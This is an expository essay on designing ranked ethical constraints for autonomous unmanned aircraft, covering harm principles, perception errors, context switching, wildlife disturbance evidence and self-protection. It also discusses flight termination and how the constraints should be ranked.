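Some constraints forbid an aircraft only to cause harm, while others also forbid it to let harm happen. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define both versions for planning software. To apply their do-no-harm principle, a program takes each bad fact that is true at the end of a plan. It then removes actions from the plan, in every possible combination, and checks whether the fact would still be true. If removing some of the actions would have avoided the harm, the plan caused it and is impermissible. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles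 via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) writes the condition compactly:

⋀ᵢ (Bad(*p*ᵢ) → ¬Caused(*p*ᵢ))

In words, the plan must not have caused any bad fact *p*ᵢ in the final state. A plan with no actions always passes. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter "Asimovian" principle, named after Asimov's first law of robotics. It forbids any plan that ends in a harm that another plan would have avoided, so even a plan with no actions can fail.

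Neither principle works for the brake failure. If the unmanned aircraft takes no action, it rolls into the manned aircraft. Do-no-harm permits this collision because there is no action to remove, but it forbids turning left because that would break runway lights that would otherwise survive. Woodgate and Ajmeri warn that do-no-harm alone can't give clear guidance when harm is inevitable, but here it gives clear guidance to hit the manned aircraft. The Asimovian principle forbids all three routes, because each one does some harm that another avoids.

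Other definitions compare what happened with an alternative. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) starts from the idea that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and measures harm against a chosen default action. Staying still is an obvious default for a parked aircraft, but an aircraft running out of fuel has no neutral default, because it will crash if it does nothing.

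*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also distinguishes harm from "strict harm". In one case, a system's action leaves a man called Bob mildly injured, when the only alternative would have injured him severely. If being uninjured is the standard, the system harmed Bob, but this is not strict harm. It would be strict harm if a third option would have left him unhurt. An accident investigator could use this distinction to ask whether the aircraft overlooked a better plan, but during the flight the agent can compare only the plans it has.

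Philosophers dispute whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but he finds his cousin unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Many readers judge the two men equally bad.

The writer of the constraint list doesn't have to settle this dispute. If the breach is "the aircraft hits a person", it applies whether the aircraft steers into her or rolls into her with failed brakes, and the planner can annotate the option of doing nothing as it would any other plan. A writer who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it can split the entry in two and rank steering into a person as the more serious breach, but that would give the agent a reason to let the aircraft roll into someone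 instead.

### Who attaches the annotations

In the 2013 design, the planner attaches the annotations. The prototype's planners contained annotations written in advance, so Dennis and colleagues assumed that the system could recognise harm.

Even those ready-made annotations have gaps. The one for rolling straight on lists a collision with the manned aircraft but not damage to the unmanned one, which would be hard to avoid in such a collision. In the head-on case, the annotation for turning left lists only a breach of the turn-right rule, although in the scenario the intruder then matches the turn and stays on a collision course. A more careful annotation would have included the risk of collision, though the agent might still have had no better option.

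Software could instead derive the annotations from predictions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a governor with a "consequence engine", which estimates the likely outcomes of each action before a separate safety and ethical logic selects among them. On an aircraft, such an engine would need a perception system to locate people and a model of the aircraft's motion to project its path. If the path crossed a person's location, the engine would add "hits a person" to the annotation. An error in the perception system or the motion model would produce a wrong annotation, even if the ethical logic were perfect.

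A population map could be a second source. Operators who use SORA already have to establish the population density of the area at risk before a flight. The agent could use the same data to recognize that a field is in a busy area when smoke or darkness hides the people in it. The map could not show whether the field is empty at that moment.

### What happens when the aircraft misses a person

In the low-fuel case, the correct annotation for landing in the field with people lists breaches of two rules, hitting people (rank 5) and the 500-foot rule (rank 2). The annotation for the road lists critical infrastructure (rank 4) and the same 500-foot rule. If the camera misses the people, the field's annotation lists only the 500-foot rule. The field then appears to be the best of the three sites, although it is the worst, and the aircraft lands there.

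The brake failure has the same problem. If the aircraft fails to detect the staff member, turning right appears to risk only damage to the aircraft, while turning left also risks the runway lights, so the agent turns right. The agent makes no reasoning error in either case. Its choices satisfy the claim in the 2016 paper by Dennis and colleagues, which covers choices made to the best of the agent's beliefs.

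Because the annotation does not count people, it is still correct if twelve people are in a field and the camera detects only one. But if one person is there and the camera detects nobody, the system does not apply the constraint. The important error rate is therefore the share of occupied sites that the system reports as empty, which can differ greatly from the share of individual people it misses.

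Suppose that a detector misses one person in ten and that its misses are independent. It would report a site with one person as empty 10 per cent of the time, but a site with three people only 0.1 per cent of the time. The real figure for the group would probably be higher, because people sitting under the same tree are likely to be missed together, but a person alone would still be in the most danger.

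The 2013 prototype had no perception system to test, so it can't provide a real figure. A developer would have to measure one using the aircraft's own camera, at the heights and in the light in which the aircraft might need to choose a site, and include people who are lying down or partly hidden in the tests. A detection score from clear daytime images would be a poor guide to detection during a forced landing at dusk.

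False alarms matter too, though they usually do less harm. If the detector mistakes a scarecrow for a person, the aircraft may reject an empty field and land on the road, where it could block traffic. A detector that reports people everywhere is useless, because "hits a person" would apply to every site and not help the agent choose between them.

In the brake-failure program, the agent concludes that all is well if it has no belief that the brakes have failed. This is the closed-world assumption: the program treats anything it does not know to be true as false. Under this assumption, a field the camera never examined counts as empty of people. A safer design would distinguish "occupied", "clear" and "unknown", and the list could include "lands at a site not confirmed clear" as a breach. This would protect people in places the aircraft had not checked, but not anyone its checks had missed.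 The amount of evidence needed to confirm that a site is clear depends on how likely a harm must be before the constraint applies.

### When the context changes

The 2013 assumption that an aircraft is in only one context at a time mostly holds for flight phases, but not for other circumstances. An aircraft can be flying over a school while landing, or taxiing in fog. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents a more flexible method. It gives each context a guard, a logical condition that is true when the context applies, and an update, which changes the system's ethical values.

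Their example is JUNO, an agent that operates in a smart home. By default, it gives a value of 10 to people being able to see and −1 to using electricity. When the guard "night" is true, the update reduces the value of seeing to 0, so JUNO has no reason to turn on the lights for people who are asleep. At each cycle, JUNO gathers information, resets its values to the defaults so that none carry over from an earlier context, and applies every update whose guard is true. It then judges the available actions and selects one.

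An aircraft could use the same method with a default list and guards such as "on the ground and moving" or "below 500 feet over a road". Several contexts could apply at once. To prevent contradictions, JUNO's designers require that contexts that can overlap give the same value to any item they both change. Aircraft contexts would need a similar check, since their rankings may conflict.

JUNO does nothing if it finds no permissible action, which would need to change for use on an aircraft. Doing nothing may be harmless in a house, but an aircraft with failed brakes would keep rolling.

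An aircraft that needs to land should switch to the emergency-landing context before it requests plans. If an aircraft in cruise receives a low-fuel alert and sends the planner only its cruise constraints, those constraints don't require the planner to note the people in a field. The agent in the 2013 head-on scenario follows the same order, switching from cruise to its emergency-avoidance phase before it looks for a route.

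A mistake about the context can be worse than failing to detect one person, because it affects several constraints at once. If a faulty landing-gear switch indicates that a taxiing aircraft is airborne, the agent drops every constraint about people on foot, even if they are clearly visible on camera. JUNO's method does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the system around the agent supplies the facts from which the agent deduces its context. On an aircraft, the agent could check the switch against airspeed and height before dropping the ground constraints.

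### Sites the designers did not foresee

No designer can write a context for every place an aircraft might come down. Dennis and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an unfamiliar site could have its own software agent. The aircraft would send that agent its general constraints, such as "do not harm people", and receive a list of what would violate each one at that site. A chemical plant's agent might reply that a hard landing near a certain tank could expose workers to gas, a danger the aircraft could not detect with its camera.

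The aircraft would keep its ranking private. Each reply would list concrete breaches of a given general constraint, and the aircraft would apply its own ranking to them, so the site would not decide how harm to people compares with harm to property. The site could still influence the choice by claiming that any landing there would harm people, and an owner who dislikes drones would have an incentive to make that claim.

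Dennis and colleagues left the proposal to future work. It requires the aircraft and the site to define the general constraints in the same way, and the JUNO paper later noted that the earlier work did not explain how an outside agent would supply its context-specific ranking. An ordinary field has no computer to answer a query, and an aircraft running out of fuel may not have time to send one. The aircraft would therefore need a cautious default list for places that do not reply. For sites with known hazards, the operator could request the same information before the flight and load it with the map.

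## Constraints that protect animals

Dennis and colleagues put "do not harm animals" second on their list, below people and above the aircraft and other property, but none of their three scenarios contains an animal, so they never had to decide what would violate the rule. If it were modelled on their "do not collide with people", an aircraft could avoid colliding with animals and still harm them, for example by hovering over a seabird colony until the parents left their eggs.

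An aircraft can harm animals by hitting them, by disturbing them, or by causing effects that last after it leaves. A disturbed animal stops what it was doing to watch the aircraft or flee from it. Lasting effects include abandoned nests, eggs lost to predators and, if flights are frequent, animals abandoning a feeding or breeding site.

### Evidence from the field

Collisions with wildlife appear to be rare in studies of small drones. *Drones, automatic counting tools, and artificial neural networks in wildlife population censusing* describes counts of waterbirds and reports no collisions in 343 cases. But the pilot of a survey drone tries to avoid the birds, and an aircraft making a forced landing may be unable to do so. Birds also start some encounters. *Impact of Drone Disturbances on Wildlife* (Afridi, Laporte-Devylder et al., 2025) mentions species that mob or attack drones in mid-air,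 and cites a raven that attacked a drone delivering coffee in Australia.

Disturbance is more common, and the distance at which it starts depends heavily on the species. For *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (2025), Velilla, Hijner and colleagues made 1,492 drone flights towards ten colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea, at heights of 5 to 50 metres. They counted a colony as disturbed when more than 10 per cent of its birds were in the air, since an average of up to 8.8 per cent were flying even when undisturbed. By that measure, 7.4 per cent of the flights caused a disturbance.

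| Species | Flights that disturbed the colony | Farthest reaction | Recommended distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich tern | 16.9% | 158 m | over 160 m |
| Common tern | 16.1% | 173 m | over 170 m |
| Herring and lesser black-backed gulls | 12.1% | 67 m | over 50 m |
| Black-headed gull | 5.6% | 126 m | over 110 m |
| Great cormorant | 0.5% | 6 m | over 50 m |
| Eurasian spoonbill | 0% | none | over 50 m |

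The recommended distance for gulls is shorter than the farthest distance at which they reacted, so an aircraft that keeps to it will still occasionally disturb a colony. The percentages for terns probably understate their sensitivity, because the team stopped flying low over a colony after low flights had repeatedly disturbed it.

These distances may not hold for larger aircraft. The two drones in the study weighed roughly 0.6 and 4 kilograms, and the birds reacted to both in much the same way. The aircraft in the scenarios of Dennis and colleagues uses a runway and is presumably much bigger. Velilla and colleagues also flew only multirotor drones and warn that fixed-wing ones might provoke stronger reactions.

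Mammals also vary in how close a drone can come before they react. According to Afridi and colleagues, grey kangaroos rarely flee unless a drone comes down to 30 metres, while giraffes become more watchful at 80 metres. Harbour seals react at 80 metres before the breeding season and at 150 metres when they are moulting.

The same bird colony can react differently to a drone from one week to the next. *Measuring behavioral responses of sea turtles, saltwater crocodiles, and crested terns* describes drone flights over terns on an Australian sandbank. All 246 birds took off when a drone passed over at 50 metres on 28 June 2017, but only one of 172 did when a drone flew at the same height eight days later.

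A drone that replaces a person on foot may reduce the total disturbance to animals. *Monitoring Colonies of Large Gulls Using UAVs* reports that gulls tend to fly up when people walk among them but not when a drone passes over. The paper did not measure disturbance systematically, and the 12.1 per cent in the table suggests that its account is somewhat optimistic.

The evidence on lasting harm is thinner and more mixed. *Drones, automatic counting tools* found no nest that birds had permanently abandoned, but it cites a Canadian study in which drones scared guillemots off their nests and predatory birds then plundered the nests. Afridi and colleagues describe a study of swifts in which a drone within 40 metres led more than 60 per cent of the birds to leave their breeding site temporarily. *Short-term exposure to unmanned aerial vehicles does not alter stress responses* compared drone flights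 near nesting tree swallows with a harmless control object. Four six-minute flights over ten days had little or no more effect on the birds' condition or breeding success than the object did. The result is weak evidence about a delivery route that passes the same nest twenty times a day, and Afridi and colleagues conclude that the effects of repeated exposure remain poorly known.

### What the aircraft can detect in flight

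Of these harms, a collision is the easiest to predict, provided that the aircraft can detect the animal. It is reasonable to expect a camera to detect cattle in an open field, but not a hare in long grass or a clutch of eggs on shingle.

An aircraft can also detect some disturbance before it turns into flight. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, use the share of a group with their heads up as a sign of alarm. One program finds the animals in each video frame, a second classifies what each is doing, and the system computes

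*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ*

where *N* is the number of animals it has found and *wᵢ* is 1 if animal *i* has its head up and 0 otherwise. If *S* stays above a threshold for three frames in a row, the system alerts the operator. With a threshold of 0.3 and a herd of eight, two raised heads do nothing and three trigger the alert.

The team ran this on recordings of seven drone missions over zebras, giraffes and wild horses. Animals fled in four of them, and the alert would have come an average of 51 seconds before they fled (range 22 to 91), which is long enough for a drone to stop or back away. But recordings can't show whether backing away would have calmed the herd, and seven missions is a very small sample. The classifier is also only about 70 per cent accurate at recognising a raised head.

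Setting the threshold is harder for an aircraft that flies without an operator. Kline and colleagues suggest about 0.5 for animals used to people and 0.2 for those that are not, adjusted further for mothers with young, the time of day and recent disturbances. They think no fixed policy can handle this variation safely, so they leave the decision to a person. For an autonomous aircraft, somebody would need to choose the threshold before take-off, and a cautious threshold is the better default when the herd is unfamiliar.

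Animals can be stressed in ways that no camera can detect. Afridi and colleagues cite a study of American black bears whose heart rates rose when a drone flew over, although the bears hardly moved. Koalas in another study showed no such change. *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise* notes that animals can have a physical stress response without obvious outward signs. The cormorants and spoonbills in the Wadden Sea may therefore have been less calm than they looked. Velilla and colleagues did not measure their heart rates or hormones.

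The aircraft cannot detect its lasting effects on animals, because a nest fails hours or weeks after the aircraft has landed. It can only use a substitute, such as its distance from a known colony during the breeding season.

### Driving birds away from a runway

Most aircraft disturb birds as a side effect, but some drones do it on purpose. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, simulates a group of drones that herd birds away from the runways of Sydney airport, rather like sheepdogs. The simulated area is a square of 20 by 20 kilometres, with the runways in one corner and a safe area for the birds in the opposite one. The birds include shorebirds, waterfowl and raptors, which move by simple flocking rules.

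The design depends on four zones around each drone, from the nearest outwards:

- **Negative influence:** the drone is so close that it stresses the birds. They speed up or take violent evasive action, which may injure them or damage the drone, and the panic can spread through the flock.
- **Positive influence:** the birds move away in a way that the drone can steer. Control is best in the middle of this zone.
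- **Alert:** the birds and the drone are aware of each other, but the birds do not move away.
- **Out of range:** the birds are beyond the alert distance.

When deciding where to move, the drone rates the birds' stress as a number between 0 and 1 for each possible direction. The number reflects how many birds that move would put in the negative zone compared with the other moves, and 0 means none. The drone tries to keep this number low while holding the flock in the middle of the positive zone. Penalty scores combine these aims with others, such as avoiding crashes.

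In this scheme, the drone infers stress from distance, on the assumption that birds are calmer when it is farther away. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the Wadden Sea figures suggest that a single set of zones would fit real birds badly, because a radius that barely disturbs a cormorant could panic a colony of terns.

Staying out of the negative zone protects the birds and also helps the mission, because panicking birds are hard to steer and might scatter across the runway. But if a flock is drifting towards a runway and time is short, the drone may have to approach fast, even though this stresses the birds and risks hitting them.

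The preprint describes this as a tension between a moral objective (caring for the birds) and a mission objective (moving them). It never discusses airline passengers, although protecting them is the main reason for keeping birds off a runway, since birds can break a windscreen or stop an engine. Protecting passengers is also a moral objective, and a constraint that forbids the drone to allow harm to people would apply to a flock near the runway. A policy that ranks people above animals then lets the drone stress the birds if no gentler plan will clear the runway in time.

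The justification also depends on air traffic. A fast approach is easy to defend when an airliner is two minutes from landing, but if the runway is closed for the night, the drone can wait for the birds to move on their own. The policy could treat "aircraft due" as a separate context and set a stricter limit on stress on the birds at all other times.

### Whether every animal counts

In the ordinary biological sense, "animals" includes insects. An aircraft kills insects on almost any summer flight, so a constraint that covered them would apply to almost every summer flight plan. That is a practical reason to narrow the constraint, but it doesn't show that insects are unimportant.

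Many moral philosophers treat sentience, the capacity to feel pain or pleasure, as the threshold for moral status. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's definition, under which something has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. An animal that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Any duty not to break a runway light is owed to the airport, because the light has no interests.

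The preprint adds the stricter condition that a creature can have an interest only if it can learn categories of things, such as "predator" or "food". This seems to be a mistake in a harm constraint, because an injured animal would be in pain whether or not it could sort objects into kinds. The preprint also reviews the long debate over whether animals can act morally, but this seems irrelevant to a harm constraint too, since newborn babies can't act morally and nobody thinks an aircraft may therefore harm them.

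The constraint could cover every animal as a precaution, because nobody knows exactly which ones are sentient. A compromise is to follow Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which covers vertebrates, along with octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Aircraft will rarely endanger these invertebrates, so limiting the constraint to vertebrates is workable. It must also be limited to animals large enough for the aircraft to detect.

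### Pets, farm animals and wild animals

A cow is both an animal and somebody's property. If the planner annotates a collision with a cow as a breach of both the animal and property constraints, the agent will prefer to hit a deer, which would suffer just as much, because that breaches only one.

One argument for this preference is that the cow's owner also loses something. Another is that people have special duties towards the animals they keep because they have made those animals dependent on them. However, the aircraft's operator has no such relationship with either animal, and someone who thinks suffering matters equally wherever it occurs would treat the two alike.

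The law favours farm animals in some ways and wild animals in others. Property law protects a cow because it has an owner, while a deer usually has no owner to compensate. But some wild animals are protected even from disturbance, a protection that farm animals lack. Velilla and colleagues note that the Birds and Habitats Directives in Europe and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act in the United States strongly protect many bird species.

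The simplest solution is to annotate any animal once, under animals, and leave the owner's loss to insurance. A ridden horse is an exception because the rider may fall if an aircraft frightens it, so "flies low over a rider" belongs with the constraints on people.

### Numbers and rarity

Because annotations don't record how many animals are affected, scaring 246 terns into the air counts the same as scaring one pigeon. Most people would find that hard to accept, as would anyone who wants to minimise total suffering. Some rights-based views discourage adding up harms to individuals, but even these can treat hundreds of casualties as worse than one.

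The two main traditions disagree more sharply about rarity. If only the welfare of each animal matters, the same injury matters equally in a rare tern and a common pigeon. Conservationists also value the population, and losing one breeding pair can hurt a small population more than a large one. All the species that Velilla and colleagues studied are declining in the Wadden Sea except the spoonbill, which was also the only one that never reacted to the drones.

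Wildlife law tends to support the conservationists' view, since statutes such as the US Endangered Species Act protect listed species. An aircraft would have difficulty identifying those species visually. Velilla and colleagues could not tell herring gulls from lesser black-backed gulls at their sites and had to group the two species together.

Rules about places are much easier to apply because an aircraft can check them against its position. Velilla and colleagues describe bans on flights over national parks and wildlife refuges in the United States and Canada, while European drone rules cover wildlife only indirectly, mostly through restrictions on protected areas. According to RSPCA Australia's *What are the effects of drones on wildlife and domestic pets?*, New South Wales requires approval for recreational drone flights in national parks. These restrictions don't protect a rare bird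 that nests on a factory roof, so the operator would need to add such sites to the map.

### Whether an animal should always outrank property

Dennis and colleagues propose ranking any harm to an animal as worse than any damage to property. The argument is that property matters only for what it does for somebody, whereas an animal's life matters to the animal. Money can also replace a greenhouse, but it can't undo an injury to a dog.

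The argument against always ranking animals above property is strongest when people depend on the property. In the low-fuel case, the aircraft might have to choose between a field with a sheep in it and a field crossed by power lines. If animals always outrank property, it will risk hitting the lines, even if they supply a hospital. The law does not support an absolute priority either. It generally allows farmers to kill animals for food and to control pests that damage crops, though it also forbids owners from being cruel to their own animals.

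"Harm" also covers too wide a range to have a single rank. If it includes disturbance, an agent that follows the 2013 order would crash into an empty barn to avoid startling some gulls. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to avoid a tern colony. Splitting the constraint into injury and disturbance solves this. A defensible order would rank killing or injuring an animal below damage to critical infrastructure but above damage to ordinary property, and rank brief disturbance below both kinds of damage.

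This order still produces poor results in some cases. Blocking an empty road for an hour breaches the infrastructure constraint, but few people would kill a cow to avoid blocking the road. Disturbance during the breeding season may also deserve a higher rank than a brief fright in winter, because eggs or chicks may die.

### Three usable wordings

Like the constraints on people, each of these describes the breach.

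The constraint **"Hits a vertebrate the size of a pigeon or larger"** can apply in every context, and the planner can check it the same way it checks for a collision with a person. The minimum size should match what tests show the aircraft can detect. The constraint doesn't cover smaller animals, eggs or any kind of disturbance.

**"Comes closer to a marked wildlife site than the distance set for that site and season."** To check this constraint, the aircraft needs only its position, the date and a map. For a mixed colony, the distance should suit the most sensitive species, as Velilla and colleagues advise. The constraint belongs in ordinary route plans as well as the emergency list, since most disturbance happens on uneventful flights. It does not protect unmapped colonies, herds that move, or birds that react from farther away than expected.

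One constraint forbids the aircraft to **keep approaching animals after they have begun to react**. A reaction could mean that any animal flees, or that the share of animals raising their heads exceeds a threshold. This constraint covers unmapped animals and adjusts to how nervous the animals are that day. It misses hidden stress, animals outside the camera's view, and parents that stay on their eggs despite being frightened. It also applies only after some disturbance has occurred.

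A drone used to clear birds from a runway would violate the third wording whenever it worked properly, and might also violate the second. Its operator could replace both wordings with "enters the negative influence zone", using a radius measured for the species at that airport.

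## Whether the aircraft should protect itself

Dennis and colleagues list "do not damage self" as their third general constraint, after those concerning people and animals. This is an odd ethical constraint because an aircraft has no interests or feelings. Any moral reason to protect it must come from how the damage would affect someone else.

### Four reasons to spare the aircraft

The most obvious reason for the aircraft to protect itself is that it is somebody's property. But the list already forbids damage to property, so the aircraft needs its own entry only if it should rank differently from a fence or a parked car. There is a good argument for ranking it lower. Unlike the owner of the fence, an operator who flies for profit has accepted the chance of losing the aircraft, can insure it and decides where it goes. EASA makes a similar distinction in its guidance on SORA, where a third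 party is someone who gets no economic benefit from the operation and has no control over its risk. The guidance also defines safety in terms of harm to "persons or property on the ground or water surface", which leaves out the aircraft in the air.

A second reason is that a crash can hurt people. But the planner already records that danger under "hits a person", and an aircraft that wrecks itself in an empty quarry endangers nobody. Some damage becomes dangerous only later. An aircraft that loses part of its tail by clipping a mast may stay up long enough to reach the next village, and a planner that considers only the collision would miss that danger. The entry "loses the ability to steer or land" would cover this for an aircraft in flight, and it belongs with the constraints on harming people. A wingtip dented while taxiing would not breach it.

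Somebody's life may also depend on the aircraft, as when it is carrying blood to a hospital or searching for a lost walker. This is a reason to protect the delivery or the search, which is not quite the same as protecting the aircraft. An agent whose only rule is "do not damage self" will protect the aircraft just as carefully on the empty flight home. It will also accept a landing that saves the aircraft but leaves the blood to spoil in a field. An entry such as "fails to deliver urgent medical cargo" avoids both mistakes, provided the operator tells the agent what is on board before each flight.

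The last reason is precedent. Asimov's third law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first law, on human safety, or the second, on obedience. The third law causes the trouble in "Runaround", the short story that introduced the laws. The robot was expensive, so its makers strengthened its self-protection, and it ends up circling a dangerous pool, neither fetching the material it was sent for nor giving up. Dubot adapted the law to aircraft and described its purpose as the "safety of goods", which again makes it a rule about property.

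So the moral reasons for self-protection all derive from other constraints. The self-protection constraint is still worth keeping for a practical reason, because without it the agent would treat a smooth landing and a wreck as equally good whenever nothing else was at risk. But whoever approves the list should look closely at where this constraint ranks, because it is the only one that mainly benefits the operator, who may also have written the list.

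### Crashing on purpose

When a crewed aircraft crashes, several people are likely to die. Dubot points out that this is not necessarily true of an unmanned aircraft. He suggests a principle he calls "sacrificability", under which the aircraft could crash in a controlled manner to reduce the risk to people and property.

He recognised that this conflicts with keeping the aircraft safe, and listed "sacrificability" versus safety among the conflicts between rules. In his example, somebody asks a low-cost aircraft to crash deliberately, in exceptional circumstances, to avoid a danger. His ranking settles part of the conflict by placing the rule on protecting the aircraft and other property below human safety and authorised orders, so the aircraft should sacrifice itself for either.

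The exception for orders is very broad. The rule that protects the aircraft also protects other people's property, so an authorised order to come down on a warehouse would override that protection too, as long as nobody got hurt. Without an order, the aircraft has no instruction to sacrifice itself for the warehouse, because the rule protects both equally. Dubot's principle mentions sparing property as well as people, but his rules ensure only that people are spared.

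Dubot also describes a case in the air, in which a crewed aircraft is converging very quickly with an unmanned one that can escape only by crossing the path of another unmanned aircraft with right of way. He would let the first unmanned aircraft break the priority rule and risk a collision that could destroy it, to protect the people aboard the crewed aircraft. He worries that other airspace users would exploit this behaviour. A pilot who knows that unmanned aircraft will always get out of the way, even if doing so could destroy them, has less reason to follow the priority rules. Dubot proposes examining the flight records afterwards, which might deter a repeat offender but can't help during the encounter.

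### Flight termination and parachutes

Some civil drones already carry equipment for ending a flight early. The FAA's glossary, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Flight Termination*, calls flight termination an "intentional and deliberate process" for use after an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another failure that makes the flight unsafe. This is narrower than Dubot's principle, under which even an aircraft in working order might crash to avoid somebody else.

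European product law requires drones in class C6, and untethered drones in class C5, to give the remote pilot a means of terminating the flight (European Commission, 2025). It must "force the descent of the UA [unmanned aircraft] and prevent its powered horizontal displacement". Both the device and its trigger must be reliable, predictable and independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system. A C5 drone also needs a way to reduce the effect of the impact. For a C6 drone, the manufacturer must state how far it is likely to travel after the pilot triggers the device, so that the operator can keep enough ground clear. These requirements come from the 1 May 2025 consolidation of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (European Commission, 2019). The EU's legal database lists a newer consolidation, dated 24 June 2025, which a designer should check before quoting the regulation.

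Under the independence requirement, the trigger has to work even when the automatic system has failed, so an agent that flies the aircraft through the autopilot can't be the required trigger. The agent may still choose to ditch in a lake, but the autopilot carries this out as an ordinary plan. The designer should also make sure that the agent cannot disable the termination device to save the aircraft. "Do not interfere with flight termination" could reasonably be a hard constraint.

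After termination, the aircraft can no longer steer under power, so where it comes down depends largely on when termination is triggered. A two-second delay could move the crash from a car park to a canal, or the reverse. A planner that proposes termination therefore needs to predict the landing area and annotate it like any other site.

Sometimes no pilot can make the decision. A rule on lost radio links, which EASA reproduces, requires the drone to have a reliable way to recover the link or, if this fails, to terminate the flight "in a way that reduces the effect on third parties". The rule does not require the drone to limit damage to itself.

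SORA goes further and can call for termination of a drone that still flies well. Under version 2.5, which EASA added to its *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* in June 2026, the crew should activate emergency procedures such as termination as soon as the aircraft reaches the edge of its operational volume, the space where the operator intends it to stay. According to EASA, these procedures must either bring the operation back under control or "minimise hazards until the flight has ended". SORA measures risk in deaths and mid-air collisions, so the loss of the drone does not count against termination.

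A deliberate crash can still cause harm. An EASA consultation text, reprinted in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), describes a flight termination system as an emergency measure and warns against assuming that the crash will stay inside the operational volume. The equipment can also fail. The FAA's guide to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* includes questions for operators about whether a parachute failed to deploy and whether a parachute or termination system deployed unexpectedly. A draft European standard, CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification*, sets tests for the system's architecture, its descent and the reduction of impact. It excludes IT security, which must be checked separately because an intruder who can trigger the system can bring down the aircraft.

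A parachute partly removes the conflict, because a slower landing is better for both the people below and the aircraft. However, if an aircraft opens its parachute beside a motorway, the wind can carry it into the traffic, so the planner has to check for people downwind as well as underneath. If a steered landing in a ploughed field would wreck the aircraft but hurt nobody, the agent should choose that over a parachute descent towards the road.

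### Where the aircraft ranks

All these sources put people ahead of the aircraft, but they disagree on whether the aircraft comes before or after other property. Dennis and colleagues give both answers in the same paper.

The general order treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, so an agent that follows it should knock over a fence to save its own wing. But two of the scenarios reverse this order. Damage to the aircraft has rank 1 in both, while damage to airport hardware, such as runway lights, has rank 2 in the brake-failure scenario and damage to objects on the ground has rank 3 in the fuel-low scenario. Since a higher rank is worse, the agent should damage its wing rather than the fence. The head-on scenario has no entry for the agent's own aircraft, apart from a general one against colliding with aircraft, so a rough emergency landing that damaged only the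 aircraft would not be penalized.

One could defend the scenario ranks on the grounds that people depend on the items ranked above the aircraft. A broken runway light could endanger the next aircraft to land at night, and an object on the ground might be a house with people in it. But Dennis and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They call each scenario's ranking a "refinement" of the general order, and a refinement should add detail without reversing the order of two items.

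The contradiction is easy to miss because it doesn't change the best choice in the paper's examples. When the brakes fail, turning left is best under either order because the other routes risk hitting a person or a manned aircraft. When fuel is low, landing on the road is better wherever the aircraft ranks, because it breaks only rules that landing beside the power lines would also break.

A small change to the brake failure makes the order matter. Suppose that the member of staff has left and that a drainage ditch runs along the right side of the runway. Turning right will put the aircraft in the ditch and bend its undercarriage, but damage nothing else. Turning left will snap off several runway lights without harming the aircraft. Going straight on is still the worst option because the manned aircraft is ahead.

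| Order | Rank of own aircraft | Rank of runway lights | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General order of Dennis and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Left, over the lights |
| Their brake-failure scenario | 1 | 2 | Right, into the ditch |
| Dubot's single rule for both | Equal | Equal | No answer |

Under Dubot's rule, each turn breaks the same constraint once. Dennis and colleagues' method for comparing plans would treat the two turns as equally ethical, and the choice might then depend on an arbitrary detail, such as which plan the program reads first.

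Neither ranking the aircraft above other property nor ranking it below always gives the cheaper result. If the aircraft costs £200,000 and the lights cost £500, most operators would rather pay for new lights, and the airport might well agree. But a £1,000 drone that crashes through a greenhouse to save itself causes more damage than it prevents, and someone else bears the loss. The case for ranking the aircraft below other property is that the operator chose to take the risk and the greenhouse's owner didn't, and that reason doesn't depend on price.

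### What the list should state

By default, an aircraft with nobody aboard should rank damage to itself just below damage to ordinary property. That puts it well below injury to people or animals, but above briefly disturbing animals. If the aircraft carries passengers, damage to it may injure them, and the planner must annotate that risk under harm to people.

An operator can agree on exceptions with known owners in advance. An airport might accept broken runway lights for payment, provided it closes the runway until it has replaced them. The list would need a separate entry, "breaks a runway light covered by the agreement", ranked below damage to the aircraft. Damage to a stranger's greenhouse would keep the default rank. Whoever writes the list has to repeat this order in every context where both kinds of damage can occur, because the agent applies only the concrete ranks.

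The list should also specify whether the agent may crash deliberately without an order, who may order it to crash, and whether such an order can override the rule against damaging other people's property. It is safer to let the agent ignore an order to crash where it would damage a warehouse if it can reach an empty field, though this departs from Dubot's ranking.

Finally, the planner has to be able to generate plans that sacrifice the aircraft. If its programmers restrict it to landings that the aircraft will survive, it will never generate a plan to land in the ditch or the lake. The agent will then have only the remaining plans to choose from, so the low rank it gives its own aircraft will make no difference.

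## Ranking the constraints and comparing plans

Once the planner has returned its plans, each with a list of the constraints it may break, the agent has to choose one. It can reject every plan that breaks a constraint, or it can compare the plans and take the least bad. Either method will find a harmless plan if one is available, but when every plan does some harm, the first method leaves the agent with no plan.

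### A veto or a ranking

Dennis and colleagues take the argument for a veto from Turilli's article *Ethical Protocols Design* (2007). A person can choose to break an ethical rule and risk the punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine, so the machine's rule has to be a prohibition that stops the action before it happens. Arkin's governor for military aircraft does this by blocking any plan that fails its check.

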